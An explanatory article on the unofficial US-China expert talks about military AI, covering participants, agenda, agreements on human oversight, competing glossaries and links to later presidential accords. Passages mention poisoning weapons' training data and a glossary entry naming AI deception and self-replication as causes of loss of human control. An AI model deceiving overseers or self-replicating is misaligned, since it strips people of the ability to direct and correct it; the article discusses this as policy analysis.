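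Chris Meserole recalled at the 2025 Brookings event that the teams had explicitly agreed to avoid publicity at the start, which took some pressure off the conversation. Each side also sent the other written memos before the early rounds. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. The receiving team can check a memo like that. For example, if one team writes that an image classifier may stop recognizing tanks when it snows, the other can see that the first team understands the problem.

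The secrecy applied more to what people said than to the meetings themselves. The day after the Munich round, the center posted a news item in which Huang listed the agenda and the members of the Chinese team.

### The teams

Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, led the Chinese team. He had trained as a physicist and had long worked on nuclear arms control. The other members were Li Chijiang, the secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association; Liu Wei, who ran a university laboratory on how people work with computers; two researchers from the center; and two senior engineers, Bai Qianqian and Hao Yinghao, from the China Electronics Technology Group. The company is state-owned and makes radar and other electronics for the Chinese armed forces. The US government had put several of the company's institutes on an export blacklist in August 2018.

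The two engineers presumably supplied technical knowledge that the center had to find outside the university. They also worked for a company with an interest in keeping the rules loose. The list dates from the second round, so the same seven people may not have attended in October.

Less is known about the American participants. In December 2020 CISS named three American project members: Meserole and Tom Stefanick of Brookings, and Nils Gilman, a vice president of the Berggruen Institute. The Berggruen Institute, one of the funders, was therefore also taking part in the discussions.

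### Four questions

John Allen's half of Fu and Allen lists four subjects on the agenda. The first was whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, or "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them. The law of war already protects hospitals from every kind of weapon, so a new rule would matter mainly for targets that are otherwise lawful, such as a radar that warns of nuclear missiles. If a drone picked out and destroyed such a radar, the country that lost the radar might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

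The second subject was proportionality and human oversight. The teams discussed proportionality in attacks that might harm civilians and in self-defense, where the law requires a response in keeping with the seriousness of the attack. Suppose a patrol boat fires a warning shot at an unmanned ship, the ship's software classifies the shot as an attack, and the ship sinks the boat. No civilian has died, but the response was excessive and has caused a crisis between two countries. An officer with time to decide might have turned the ship around.

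The third was data. The teams asked whether some kinds of data should be off limits for training weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. An intelligence service could, for instance, slip photographs of schools labeled as barracks into an enemy's training data. The finished weapon might pass its tests and then attack a school. Armies have always tried to make enemy weapons miss and are unlikely to stop, but promising not to redirect those weapons at civilians would be a much smaller concession. The promise would still be hard to enforce, because the sabotage is secret and a government that had bombed a school by mistake could blame poisoned data.

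The last subject was what China and the United States should do to build international norms. At the third round, participants broadly agreed on one concrete task, setting up a mechanism for managing crises that involve AI. For example, if a software fault sent an unmanned aircraft across a border, one government could call the other at once to explain, though this would help only if the other side believed the explanation. Other countries could later join or copy the arrangement.

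### What the teams agreed

Fu and John Allen published their essays in December 2020 in *Noema*, a magazine of the Berggruen Institute. They wrote separately, and their accounts differ.

According to Allen, both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly its rules on distinction and proportionality, and that the people who develop and operate them should be trained and held responsible. They also agreed that the weapons should work under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue. Their shared worries included that machine learning fails in unexpected ways and that fast systems could escalate a conflict. They wanted more testing and more research on AI whose decisions people can explain.

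None of this obliged either army to give up a weapon, and the word "appropriate" can be read in many ways. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so an American official could accept Allen's wording without changing any policy. The directive, quoted in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

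The center's report on the third round describes the same consensus in stricter terms. According to the report, the members agreed that there should "always be human supervision throughout the process" when AI makes decisions autonomously. The two texts would therefore allow different weapons. For example, a ship's defenses may have only seconds to stop a missile, so the officer who switched them on can hardly supervise every step, but has arguably exercised appropriate oversight.

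In her essay, Fu reports that both sides agreed on the need for restraint, then writes that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Allen mentions no such prohibition. Read literally, it would rule out every decision aid that existed, since Fu also writes that AI cannot accurately reflect human responsibility. She may have been adding her own recommendation.

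Some proposals came only from the Chinese side. The best known would sort weapons into five grades: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The names resemble the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Fu thought grades would make it easier to say what people must do at each level. But she didn't define them, and many weapons have more than one mode. For example, the same air defense system can be set to wait for an operator's approval or to fire by itself.

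Chinese experts also suggested a "traffic light" rule, which would forbid AI-enabled weapons to attack civilian targets and limit them to fully identified military ones. Those two conditions account for red and green, but the center's summary doesn't explain amber, which would presumably cover unclear cases, such as a truck that might be carrying either ammunition or food.

### Why Fu preferred rules to a ban

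Fu began her essay with the experts who want a complete ban on weapons that can identify and kill people by themselves. She didn't join them because, she argued, countries would be unlikely to agree on a ban, any negotiations would drag on, and AI was developing so fast that its military use was "all but inevitable". She thought it more practical to hold the weapons to existing international law and build further rules from there. In a speech at Tsinghua on 18 December, which Zheng reported from a transcript in *China-US relations*, Fu attributed the view that weaponization was inevitable to "experts".

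Her first reason is strong, because the UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus and a single government can block an agreement. But a ban can do some good without the great powers. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, though China, Russia and the United States have not. Her second reason is weaker coming from China, since China and the United States were doing more than anyone else to make it true.

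Existing law may also be stricter than Fu's position suggests. She wrote that it was uncertain whether current AI could distinguish soldiers from civilians or avoid excessive harm. An army can't lawfully use a weapon in a town if the weapon can't tell the two apart, so governments that applied the law faithfully would have to keep many AI weapons out of cities. But under Fu's approach each government would judge its own weapons, while a ban would give outsiders a clearer rule to cite.

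The five grades also fit the position China had taken at the UN in 2018, when it supported a ban only on a very narrow class of fully autonomous weapons. Governments could use such a scale to prohibit the top grade and keep the other four. That could be a useful compromise or a loophole, depending on where the top grade begins.

Fu still wanted governments to act early, as she had argued in 2019. She proposed an international committee on AI made up of researchers, officials and policy specialists, modeled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had discussed nuclear weapons since 1957.

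### Accounts from inside the room

Allen wrote that the shared understandings were the experts' and not necessarily their governments'. The experts and the institutions that organized the talks wrote nearly all the public accounts of them. Zheng's newspaper report is an exception, but it is based on the organizers' speeches and essays. These early accounts don't describe any arguments during the talks or name anyone who objected, so they are better evidence of what both sides were willing to publish than of how much they agreed on.

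The organizers describe even the basic facts differently. CISS calls the subject AI and "international security", which emphasizes relations between countries, while Brookings calls it AI and "national security", which emphasizes how each country protects itself. The agenda was the same. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) says that the teams met in "neutral countries". That is true of the Munich meetings, but the first round took place in Beijing.

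### Later rounds

By the fifth round, on 30 October 2021, Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology had become the Chinese project lead. The university belongs to the Chinese military, so his role brought the talks closer to the people who would use the weapons. More than 20 members met by video and discussed five hypothetical scenarios in which autonomous systems escalated a conflict.

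Jacquelyn Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States had made the mistake. Participants could then discuss an accident without defending their own country. At later in-person meetings, Chinese and American experts played on the same teams. The Chinese side sometimes wrote the scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between the two sides' choices showed what each considered most dangerous.

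The teams were also comparing definitions. In August 2024 each side published its own glossary, because they had decided not to seek a single compromise text. The Chinese glossary is CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Brookings stresses that none of the American definitions is official. The American entry on "meaningful human control" requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that the weapon be properly tested. This is much more specific than the "appropriate" oversight of 2020.

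A later example, the term "loss of control," shows why the work was slow. The American glossary describes it as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, and lists deception and self-replication as possible causes. CISS reported in January 2026 that Chinese writing had no established definition and generally treated the term as the opposite of control. The Chinese side would therefore first have to settle how much control is enough. An officer may be able to stop a weapon without understanding why it chose a target, and it isn't obvious whether that is enough control.

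There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

### The governments begin to talk

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) says the two sides agreed to discuss their concerns and share their domestic approaches, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems. Ryan Hass, who by then had spent years in the unofficial talks, called the meeting "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast in 2026. He said the diplomats had not prepared it properly and the two sides arrived with different expectations. The Biden administration did not hold a second meeting.

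In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first session, held that September, was part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of their agreement, both from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In one, humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and in the other, no major military operation should begin without a human. Under the second version, a general could approve a campaign and let software choose each target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump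 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

### Did the unofficial talks influence the official ones?

Participants' largest claim is about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use them. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who led the American delegation in later rounds, said in 2025 that the teams had already agreed on this point and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest went further, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

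The order of events supports Kahl's account. In the spring of 2024, some months before Lima, Brookings described the teams' agreement on nuclear decisions. Kahl had also served in the Biden administration, so he knew the people an idea would have to reach. But the Pentagon had publicly committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, so American officials did not need a think tank to suggest it. The talks could have mattered more in Beijing, where the reasoning behind the decision is not public. Forrest's version is harder to accept because the glossaries were two separate documents and came out less than three months before the presidents met.

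The 2026 incident channel also resembles the crisis mechanism that the teams called for in October 2020. The resemblance is weak evidence, because governments have set up hotlines for dangerous technologies since 1963 and could easily have thought of another on their own.

There is also evidence on the other side. Gregory Allen, who later directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI center, has written that the Defense Department twice tried to put AI risks on the agenda of talks with the Chinese military, and that the Chinese side refused both times. Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua center's own 2026 volume, advised the two governments to build on principles they already shared and not to rush into substantive military talks.

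In 2025, Xiao Qian claimed more modestly that the project had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, but that political tension had limited its progress. The continued meetings are evidence that it met those aims. Its influence on governments is harder to trace. R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, said that track two gives officials "total deniability" because they can use an idea from the talks without ever acknowledging where it came from.
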